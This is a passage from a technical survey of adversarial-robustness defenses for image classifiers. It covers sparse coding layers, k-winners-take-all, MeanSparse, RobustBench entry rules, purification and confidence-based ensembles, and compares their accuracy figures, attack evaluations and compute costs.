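The term d_l·x charges the unit in proportion to how well its atom matches the input x. The term −u_l is a leak that stops the state from growing forever. The sum is the inhibition from every active unit m, which pushes unit l down in proportion to m's output and the similarity of their atoms. The output a_l is the state moved toward zero by λ, or zero if the state is smaller than λ.

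The three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) show the difference between the two methods. For the patch (0.5, 0.5), a single projection gives coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. Keeping the two largest selects the diagonal atom and one of the others, which together reconstruct the patch as (1.0, 0.5) or (0.5, 1.0). With LCA and λ = 0.1, all three units switch on at first. The diagonal unit charges fastest and inhibits the other two until their states fall below the threshold. The diagonal unit settles at 0.61 and the others at zero, which reconstructs the patch as about (0.43, 0.43).

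This description is better but still vulnerable to attack. Raising both pixels by 8/255 raises the diagonal unit's output from 0.61 to 0.65, and nothing in the layer removes the change. The encoder gap that Sulam and colleagues measure concerns which atoms can enter a code of this kind, not how strongly the active ones respond. Bakiskan and colleagues discard such changes by keeping only the sign of each coefficient. An attacker can also differentiate through the LCA updates, because each one has usable gradients.

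Kim and colleagues used LCA to rebuild CIFAR-10 images before classification. They tested it on gradient-free attacks that alter one, three or five pixels. The gain in accuracy barely changed as they raised λ from 0.05 to 1.0, although the share of active units fell from 24.65% to 2.83%. A well-chosen blur gave a larger gain but with more distortion. They left out gradient attacks because they believed these often distort small images beyond recognition, so the experiment does not measure robustness at 8/255.

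### LCANets

LCANets, presented at ICML 2022, replace the first stage of an ordinary convolutional network with an LCA layer and pass the sparse code straight to the classifier without rebuilding the image. Teti found that their clean accuracy was competitive with that of standard networks on image and video action recognition. Their accuracy was significantly higher on corrupted images, such as the noisy and blurred test images of CIFAR-10-C.

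The Teti experiments compare LCANets with VOneNets, from *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), which put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary network. VOneNets need either recordings from neurons or a handmade model of them, while LCA needs only a dictionary. On a set of action videos, LCANets were competitive under a black-box attack. They failed under PGD when the attacker had full knowledge of the LCA layer, which contradicted earlier hypotheses that sparse coding layers would resist such attacks. Most earlier tests had used attacks computed on standard networks, without knowledge of the sparse layer.

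The same failure appears in audio classification. *LCANets++* (2023), a follow-up that Teti co-wrote, compares a plain network, a network with one LCA layer, and a network with several. All three rows of the table show results under white-box attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.03 | One-step attack, budget 0.01 | One-step attack, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
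| Plain | 86.6% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 43.9% | 1.7% |
| One LCA layer | 93.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Several LCA layers | 95.0% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 41.4% |

A single LCA layer raised clean accuracy by seven points but made the network far easier to attack. The apparent robustness of the network with several layers may reflect gradient masking, because its results show two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Tripling the budget lowered its accuracy under PGD by only two points, and at 0.03 the one-step attack lowered accuracy more than PGD did. Its true robust accuracy at 0.03 is at most 41.4% and may be much lower.

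LCA layers were more useful in front of adversarially trained networks. Teti reports that adding one significantly increased robustness to both corruptions and attacks on CIFAR-10, and proposes the layer as a ready-made front end for such networks. This fits how the layer works, because its gradients stay usable and so the attack that generates the training images can find strong perturbations through it.

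### Sparsity that changes at test time

When a layer solves a sparse coding problem, the defender can also change the penalty λ after training. *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the first convolutional layer of a ResNet with a convolutional sparse coding layer. This layer takes two steps of a fast iterative algorithm toward solving the sparse coding problem for a whole image or feature map x at once. Its output z gives the position and strength of each atom used, and the sum of these placed atoms, A(z), approximates x. The atoms are weights learned from labeled images along with the rest of the network.

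Clean accuracy hardly changed with ResNet-18 as the base. Compared with the ordinary network, it fell from 95.54% to 95.20% on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on CIFAR-100 (from 77.82% to 78.31%) and ImageNet (from 68.98% to 69.47%). Training was only about 6% slower on CIFAR-10.

The layer's reconstruction A(z) need not match the input exactly, and the difference between them, the residual, can absorb noise. Dai and colleagues cite a theorem guaranteeing that if λ grows in proportion to the L2 norm of the noise, and the true code is sparse enough, no wrong atom enters the code and the code's error grows at most in proportion to the noise. They therefore trained with λ = 0.1 and raised it for noisy test images. To choose the test-time λ, they added noise of known strength to training images, recorded the size of the residual and the best λ for each strength, and fitted a line relating the two.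 This method assumes that the defender knows the type of noise.

On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, accuracy averaged over five severity levels was 44.43% for the ordinary network, 50.58% with λ left at 0.1, and 64.92% with the adjusted λ. At the highest severity, where the fitted λ was 0.94, the three accuracies were 23.45%, 27.92% and 48.84%. The 2026 layers of Qin and colleagues refine this design and did slightly better on the same noise.

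Against PGD at 8/255, the sparse network had 0.11% accuracy with λ = 0.1 and 35.18% after the researchers tuned λ. At an L2 budget of 0.5, tuning raised accuracy from 29.95% to 62.80%. But the researchers computed the perturbations on the network with λ = 0.1 and classified the perturbed images with the tuned λ, so the attack did not target the network that classified the images. The layer has usable gradients, and a white-box attacker would take them at the tuned λ. The comparison also lists no clean accuracy at that λ, and a defender would have to use a single λ for every image or detect which ones had been attacked. The 35.18% therefore measures how poorly perturbations transfer between two settings of λ, and is not comparable with the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

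### k-winners-take-all

Competition can also take place inside every layer, as in k-winners-take-all, one of the 13 defenses that failed in the 2020 audit. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the usual activation function (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, with one that keeps only a layer's k largest values. A fixed sparsity ratio γ determines k, so with γ = 0.1 each layer keeps a tenth of its values.

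The jumps that mislead gradient attacks occur whenever the winners change. Suppose two units have outputs of 3.00 and 2.99, the next layer multiplies them by 5 and −5, and k is 1. Only the first output passes, so the next layer receives 15. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.01, the winner changes and the next layer receives −15.05. With ReLU, both outputs would pass, and the next layer's input would only change from 0.05 to −0.05. Xiao and colleagues proved that in wider layers, smaller changes to the image cause such jumps. Training still works because different images activate nearly separate sets of units, so a change in the weights affects few images at once.

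They tested the rule on a ResNet-18 with several training methods and reported the lowest accuracy across five or six attacks at a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Clean images only | k-winners, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial training | k-winners, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |
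| Adversarial training | k-winners, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-winners, γ = 0.2 | 80.4% | 51.5% |
| TRADES | k-winners, γ = 0.1 | 76.6% | 55.0% |

Under TRADES, the version with γ = 0.2 appeared to improve both clean accuracy and robustness. Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA could not break the defense, because they knew of no smooth approximation of the rule and the errors of any approximation would accumulate across layers.

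The averaged-gradient attack of Tramèr and colleagues did not need a stand-in. It reduced the adversarially trained network to 0.16% accuracy and the γ = 0.1 network trained on clean images to 0%. They had first tried ordinary PGD with 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated without rising on average, and adversarial examples turned up seemingly by chance. The loss around an image consists of many small plateaus, and a gradient is valid only on the plateau where the attacker computes it.

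The original tests missed this for several reasons. Two of the attacks searched for small L2 perturbations although the budget was L-infinity, and none used restarts. The black-box test used perturbations computed on a different network, and the adversarially trained version with γ = 0.1 kept 73.4% accuracy against them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such transferred attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they cannot normally disprove a claim of about 50% accuracy.

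The rule probably undermined adversarial training as thermometer encoding did, by weakening the training attack. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* presents a later variant that divides each layer into small blocks of units, picks each block's winner at random, and adds PGD-based adversarial training. It combines abrupt switching with randomness, and both have made gradient attacks unreliable before, so its claims need to be tested with an attack that averages over both the random winners and the abrupt switches.

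### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add sparsity only after adversarial training is complete. They start from the idea that adversarial training weakens non-robust features without eliminating them. In most channels (a channel is the set of values that one filter produces across an image), many values lie close to the channel's average. Values that occur so often carry little information about the label, but an attacker can still push them around. The method removes this small variation:

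1. Take an adversarially trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Run the whole training set through it once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel just before each activation function.
3. Choose one number α for the whole network. Each channel's threshold is then ασ, so channels that vary more have wider bands.
4. Insert an operator before each activation function that replaces a value a with μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ and leaves it unchanged otherwise.
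5. Try several values of α and keep the one with the best robust accuracy that does not noticeably lower clean accuracy.

If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. Values between 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.2, and values outside that band stay as they are. An attack that moves a value from 0.15 to 0.25 therefore doesn't change the output, but one that moves it from 0.29 to 0.31 changes the output from 0.2 to 0.31. The operator enlarges small changes that cross the edge of the band, as rounding does for pixels. If the channel's values follow a bell curve, about 16% of them lie inside the band when α is 0.2.

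Amini and colleagues also considered training with the operator. Its gradient is zero inside the band, where values are most concentrated, so training would stall unless the threshold started at zero and grew slowly. They found no good schedule for that growth and left the weights unchanged.

The method raised AutoAttack accuracy on every leading network in the table and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.05 points.

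| Network and budget | Clean accuracy, before → after | AutoAttack accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |

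The first row is the record result, built on the largest network from the 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues. The improvement is 157 more images out of 10,000.

The best threshold depends on the network. The next table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a weaker attack than full AutoAttack.

| α | RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | RaWideResNet, ImageNet |
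|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 93.27% / 73.87% | 78.02% / 60.28% | 73.58% / 52.24% |
| 0.15 | 93.27% / 74.40% | 78.00% / 60.62% | 73.24% / 53.38% |
| 0.25 | 93.24% / 74.74% | 77.94% / 61.12% | 72.82% / 53.92% |
| 0.35 | 93.04% / 74.55% | 77.74% / 61.54% | 71.74% / 52.92% |
| 0.50 | 92.37% / 72.37% | 76.90% / 62.32% | 61.78% / 43.06% |

At thresholds up to about 0.25, the CIFAR-10 network gained robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Above that, clean accuracy fell faster and the robustness gain disappeared. A threshold of 0.50 gave ConvNeXt-L its best robust accuracy, but it lowered the ImageNet RaWideResNet's clean accuracy by twelve points and its robust accuracy by nine.

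On a small ResNet-18 with α = 0.2, accuracy under Auto-PGD rose by between one and three points with each of six activation functions, and by a similar amount after TRADES training. The modified network was slightly worse than the original at attack budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, because it had lost a little clean accuracy, but better from 3/255 upward. Without adversarial training, the method barely improved robustness. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images had 0.00% accuracy at 8/255 before the change and at most 0.01% after it.

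### Whether MeanSparse masks gradients

The operator has a zero gradient inside the band, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. The masking is partial because most values lie outside the band, where gradients still pass through. Amini and colleagues ran two checks on the ResNet-18.

They first ran the gradient-free Square Attack. With α = 0.2, accuracy under this attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30%, a larger gain than the 1.25 points under Auto-PGD. This is only moderate evidence that masked gradients do not explain the whole gain, because Square Attack was already eight points weaker than Auto-PGD on the original network. Flat regions can also slow a random search, since a small trial change may have no effect.

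They then built an adaptive attack with full knowledge of every mean and threshold. Along with raising the classifier's loss, it penalizes changes to values that lie inside a band for the clean image, so that the perturbation acts through values that the operator lets through. In the formula, λ sets the strength of the penalty, m marks the values inside a band, and z and z^δ are the values before and after the perturbation δ:

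maximize CE(f(x + δ), y) − λ Σ ‖m · (z − z^δ)‖

| α | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 84.59% | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| 0.20 | 84.32% | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| 0.35 | 83.51% | 55.50% | 55.26% |

The adaptive attack reduced the two-to-four-point gain by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. But it still computes gradients through the operator, so it gets no gradient from values inside a band, even those near an edge that a slightly larger perturbation would move out. BPDA would avoid this by treating the operator as the identity on the backward pass. An attacker could also compute perturbations on the original network, without the operator, and try them on the modified one. According to Tramèr and colleagues, transferred attacks can be strong when the attacker has a nearly identical model that is easier to attack, as is the case here. The published checks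 include neither test, and both adaptive results are for the ResNet-18, not the network with the record. The 75.28% is therefore best read as an upper limit, like other AutoAttack scores for networks with flat regions, and some of the 1.57-point gain may disappear under stronger attacks.

However, a collapse like that of k-winners-take-all is unlikely. The weights come from ordinary adversarial training, whose attack had informative gradients, and the operator changes only small deviations from the mean. Even if the operator added no robustness, the record network would probably keep close to the 73.71% it had before.

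### Before, during or after training

The effect of sparsity depends mostly on how it changes the attack used in training. An LCA layer in front of the network leaves that attack with usable gradients, and the combination improved on adversarial training alone. The k-winners rule, applied in every layer, deprived the attack of usable gradients. MeanSparse is applied after training, so it cannot affect the attack. This limits the risk but also the possible gain, because the weights cannot adapt to the sparser signals.

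MeanSparse also takes very little compute. The pass over the CIFAR-10 training set took 102 seconds for the RaWideResNet-70-16, and attacks on the modified network ran only about 2% slower. By comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues gained 2.1 points of AutoAttack accuracy by going from their 79-million-parameter network to their largest training run. Even if a better attack halved the gain from MeanSparse, it would still be worth two minutes of computation, but the method requires a network that has already been adversarially trained.

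Newer work on competition between units has focused on networks without adversarial training. *Filter competition results in more robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gao and Spratling, 2025) builds competition between filters into the convolutional layers. *ConwayNet* (2026) adds inhibition between neighboring units, with rules inspired by the Game of Life. The inhibition helped most against noise in shallow networks whose first inhibiting layer reads the image directly, and less in a wide residual network. Pasting a bright 10 by 10 square onto MNIST digits changed 17.0% of the correct predictions with inhibition and 21.3% without it. With longer training, a plain two-layer network kept gaining robustness to noise while the one with inhibition did not, so part of the advantage depends on when training stops. Neither the noise tests nor the pasted-square test can replace a white-box L-infinity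 attack.

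## Comparing the defense families on one scale

Headline accuracy figures for different defenses rarely come from the same experiment, so the gaps between them reflect differences in testing as well as in the defenses. A fair comparison uses the same network architecture, training data, perturbation budget and attack strength.

Architecture alone can account for a large gap in robust accuracy. With ordinary adversarial training, *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* reported 42.03% for a ResNet-32, while Wang and colleagues, who used a stronger attack, reported 50.96% for a WideResNet-28-10. A larger network doesn't help every defense family. Against *DiffAttack* on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 46.88% robust accuracy when a WideResNet-28-10 classified the purified images and 45.31% with the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

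Attack strength is the hardest of the four to hold fixed. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 67.9% robust accuracy for its own purification method and 42.2% for DiffPure. It tested its own method with a 200-step BPDA attack, but took the DiffPure figure from another paper, whose attack also averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. The 26-point lead may come from a better purifier, a weaker attack or both. PurSAMERE also has lower clean accuracy than DiffPure, 84.6% against 92.5%.

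### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench, the leaderboard behind many of the figures for adversarial training, is the main attempt to hold the attack and the budget fixed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and they run AutoAttack on every submitted model themselves. A submission needs a public paper and the trained weights, which can stay private. If another attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists that figure too.

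Three rules limit which defenses can enter:

- The classifier must in general have nonzero gradients with respect to the image. This excludes classifiers that round their input, and Croce and colleagues cite thermometer encoding as an example.
- The classifier must give the same output every time for the same image. This excludes random resizing, diffusion purification and the 2020 sparse front end.
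- The classifier must not solve an optimization problem for each image, because differentiating through the solver is difficult or very expensive. This excludes Defense-GAN, which searches for the closest image its generator can produce.

The 2021 sparse front end has no randomness, but its sign function breaks the first rule. The rules exclude most of the input transformations, purifiers and encodings that compete with adversarial training. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that each one needs its own adaptive attack that can't be standardized. They acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

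AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets the rules. The software therefore prints a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack reduces accuracy to more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. In the original leaderboard, only the k-winners-take-all network triggered this warning. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the network's measured accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, still far above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues found.

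The leaderboard marks models trained on extra data, since such data improves both clean and robust accuracy. But its 2021 listing did not mark a network trained on additional synthetic images, so anyone comparing two entries has to check whether either was trained on such images.

### Clean accuracy against undefended networks

RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of each defended network but not that of an undefended network of the same design. Bunzel added the undefended accuracy in July 2026 for 186 models from the leaderboard. The gap is the defended model's clean accuracy minus the undefended model's, so a negative gap means the defense lowered clean accuracy. When a design had no published figure, Bunzel used a related network as a stand-in, such as a WideResNet-40-8 for a WideResNet-70-16. Of the 184 matches, 94 are stand-ins.

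| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points | −7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points | −4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points | −13.96 points (10 models) |
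| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points | −8.52 points (30 models) |

On CIFAR-10, a typical defended network mislabels seven or eight more clean images per hundred than an undefended network of the same design. The gap widens to 12.01 points against the best undefended model of any design, which has 99.50% clean accuracy, but part of that gap comes from that model's better architecture and training data.

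The CIFAR-100 gap for all matches is probably too large. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in scored 95.34%. Bunzel lists the same accuracy for that stand-in on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 comparison seems to use the stand-in's CIFAR-10 score. The 13.96-point gap from the ten exact matches is more reliable, though ten models are a small sample.

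Some figure captions in the survey also contradict its tables. According to one caption, every CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy below 64%, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. The tables match the accuracies in the original papers, so they are the better source.

The models date from 2018 to 2024, so the averages don't cover work from the last two years. Mean clean accuracy rose from 87.14% for CIFAR-10 models published in 2018 to 93.16% for those published in 2023, and from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024 for ImageNet models. No model in the survey beat its matched baseline by more than 0.40 points.

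### Claimed and surviving robustness

Other researchers have attacked most of the excluded defenses. The next table compares the first published figure for an example of each family with the lowest accuracy under later attacks. All rows are for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, except random resizing, which its designers tested on ImageNet.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | First claimed robust accuracy | Lowest accuracy under later attacks |
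|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with generated images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | None lower known |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 78.0% without the defense | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (purification) | 95% without the defense | 46% | 9% |
| DiffPure (purification) | 89.02% | 70.64% | 39.45% by majority of ten copies, 17.19% if all ten must be right |
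| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 89.88% | 79.16% | 30% |
| Multi-resolution ensemble | 90.20% | 71.88% | 10.9% |
| Sparse front end, 2021 | 85.45% | 37.33% | No independent attack known |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% | No independent adaptive attack known |

Later attacks lowered robust accuracy by less than two points for the 2017 adversarially trained network and by 31 to 61 points for the other CIFAR-10 defenses that independent groups attacked. The 2024 network, MeanSparse and the sparse front end have no later figures. AutoAttack suits the 2024 network, which has ordinary gradients, so its score is probably close to its true robust accuracy. MeanSparse and the sparse front end both contain flat regions, so their scores are less trustworthy.

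Recent purification papers still report results that match adversarial training. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) compares the two with the same WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the purifier reached 92.03% clean and 64.97% robust accuracy, against 91.12% and 63.35% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it had higher clean accuracy (70.03% against 68.06%) but lower robust accuracy (33.51% against 35.65%). Using the same attack favors the purifier, because AutoAttack is strong against adversarially trained networks but, as Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure showed, weak against purifiers.

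### Choosing a network at random

A defense with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than adversarial training, such as the 2021 sparse front end, is hard to judge. A simple, useful baseline is to classify each image with either an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, chosen at random.

Let p be the probability of choosing the adversarially trained network. If c₀ is the clean accuracy of the undefended network, and c₁ and r₁ are the clean and robust accuracy of the other one, then on average

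clean accuracy = p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀

robust accuracy ≥ p × r₁.

The second line assumes that the attacker knows both networks but must fix the perturbation before the draw. On an image that the adversarially trained network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, the defender gets the right answer whenever the draw selects that network. The undefended network adds no correct answers if the attack always fools it. The true figure can be a little higher, because some images may have no single perturbation that fools both networks.

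The 2021 experiments used an undefended ResNet-32 with 92.66% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 79.41% clean and 42.03% robust accuracy. To match the front end's clean accuracy of 85.45%, the defender needs

p = (92.66 − 85.45) / (92.66 − 79.41) = 7.21 / 13.25 = 0.544,

which gives a robust accuracy of 0.544 × 42.03% = 22.9%. The front end has 37.33%, or 14.5 points more. Its balance between the two accuracies is therefore much better than anyone could get by alternating between existing networks.

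The 2020 version fails this test. Bakiskan and colleagues compared it with an undefended network, which had 93.10% clean accuracy, and an adversarially trained one, which had 79.41% clean and 42.05% robust accuracy. Choosing randomly between these two networks matches the front end's clean accuracy of 80.06% if the adversarially trained one is used with probability p = 13.04 / 13.69 = 0.953. Robust accuracy is then 40.1%, slightly higher than the front end's 39.53%. Another of their baselines, adversarial training with a single attack step, had higher clean and robust accuracy than the front end.

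The design was better than its published setting suggests. The variant that kept five coefficients per patch had 85.26% clean accuracy and 38.63% robust accuracy, while the random choice reaches 24.1% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

The 14.5-point lead of the 2021 version depends on the attack used to measure it. The front end kept 46.89% robust accuracy against an attack with ten random restarts and 38.43% with 100 restarts. Sending gradients through more coefficients lowered that to 37.33%. The paper reports no run with more than 100 restarts, and no result for the transfer attack that was strongest in 2020. If a better attack brought robust accuracy below 22.9%, choosing at random between two ordinary networks would do at least as well.

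Thermometer encoding falls below its baseline. Athalye and colleagues measured 30% robust accuracy for the encoded network and 47% for the adversarially trained network of 2017. The encoded network's clean accuracy is 89.88%. Mixing the 2017 network with its undefended counterpart to match that clean accuracy would give about 32% robust accuracy.

The baseline is useful for comparison but would make a poor defense, because an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly will soon reach the undefended network. Each draw avoids that network with probability p = 0.544, so the chance that ten draws in a row all avoid it is about 0.2%. The 2021 front end has no randomness, so resubmitting a failed picture does not help the attacker.

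### Combining two networks by confidence

A defender who can run both networks on every image can do much better than choosing between them at random. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the outputs of an accurate undefended network and an adversarially trained one, without training either further. It relies on adversarially trained networks being much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Undefended networks, by contrast, are often extremely confident in the wrong label that an attack produces.

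The method adds the two networks' probabilities, weighting the undefended network by 1 − α and the robust network by α, where α is at least one half. The undefended network's output is set to 1 for its chosen label and 0 for the others, so an attacker cannot raise its contribution above 1 − α by making it more confident. The robust network's label stands whenever its probability leads the next one by at least (1 − α)/α.

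Suppose the robust network's weight α is 0.6 and the undefended network gives "cat" a probability of 1. If the robust network gives "frog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05, the total is 0.54 for "frog" and 0.43 for "cat", so "frog" wins. If it gives "frog" 0.50 and "cat" 0.40, the totals are 0.30 and 0.64, and "cat" wins. When the robust network decides this narrowly on a clean image, it is usually wrong, and the undefended network can correct it.

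Bai and colleagues also transform the robust network's logits to widen the difference between confident and hesitant predictions. They standardize the logits, shift them, push small values toward zero and raise the result to a power, which is 4 on CIFAR-10. A fourth power turns scores of 2 and 1 into 16 and 1. They choose the transformation's three settings together with α by trying 512 combinations on 1,000 images. They require the correct class to keep a sufficient lead on 98.5% of the images that the robust network gets right under attack (99% on ImageNet).

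| Dataset and budget | Undefended network, clean | Robust network, clean and AutoAttack | MixedNUTS, clean and adaptive AutoAttack | Robust accuracy of a random choice at the same clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98.50% | 93.27%, 71.07% | 95.19%, 69.71% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 91.38% | 75.22%, 42.67% | 83.08%, 41.80% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 86.18% | 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% | 38.6% |

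The largest gain is on CIFAR-100, where the combination adds 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Part of this gain comes from the large additional image collections used to train the undefended networks. Bai and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this effect, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and WideResNet-34-10 networks. Combining an undefended network with a strongly regularized TRADES network gave a better balance than training TRADES networks at intermediate regularization weights. Training one larger TRADES network, with the same total size as the pair, did not help.

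The all-or-nothing vote has no gradient, so a standard attack would give misleading results. Bai and colleagues instead computed the attack on a smooth version of the combined model and applied it to the real one. On CIFAR-100, an attack that had to go through the full logit transformation left 42.97% accuracy, and Square Attack then fooled 12 more images. An attack that partly bypassed the transformation lowered accuracy to 41.80%, and Square Attack then fooled no further images. The designers ran these tests themselves, but a collapse under other attacks is unlikely because most of the robustness comes from an ordinary adversarially trained network, and the other network cannot overrule its confident answers.

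### Training and inference costs

The families also differ in when they require extra computation. Adversarial training requires most of it during training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten attack steps, each iteration takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. The trained network classifies an image in one pass, like any other, but that pass often takes a lot of computation because robust networks tend to be large. The WideResNet-70-16 in the comparison by Bai and colleagues needs about 78 billion arithmetic operations per CIFAR image, and the robust network they used on CIFAR-10 needs 121 billion. Their undefended ResNet-152 needs 30 billion and has higher clean accuracy than either.

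The sparse front end avoids most of the computation that adversarial training requires. Bakiskan and colleagues trained its classifier on clean images for 70 epochs (passes through the training images) and their adversarially trained baseline for 100 epochs with ten-step attacks. Each baseline iteration took nine times as much computation, so training the baseline took roughly 13 times as much in total, leaving aside the front end's small decoder. Evaluating the defense took longer than building it, since one run of the default attack took 3.5 hours. The 2020 version processes each test image ten times, and the 2021 version processes it once.

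Encodings add little computation because they enlarge only the network's first layer. But the published thermometer defense also needed adversarial training, so it did not avoid that computation. MeanSparse also adds almost no computation, but it requires an adversarially trained network.

Purification shifts computation to test time. The defender can use a pretrained diffusion model and an ordinary classifier, but DiffPure with its usual CIFAR-10 setting runs the diffusion network 100 times for each image. The majority vote over ten copies, which gave its best result against repeated attempts, takes 1,000 runs. Using fewer denoising steps reduces the computation, and Nguyen and Ta report competitive results with a single purification cycle. An evaluator must also repeat the whole chain for every attack step and every random draw. *ADBM* calls this amount of computation "high yet worthwhile",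 since attacks that used less had overstated DiffPure's robustness.

MixedNUTS needs no training beyond that of its two networks. Finding its settings requires an attack on the robust network, which took about an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-100 and nearly three for ImageNet, followed by a search that takes about ten seconds on a laptop. At test time, running both networks takes 25% more computation than running the robust network alone on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and about 100% more on ImageNet, where the two networks are nearly the same size.
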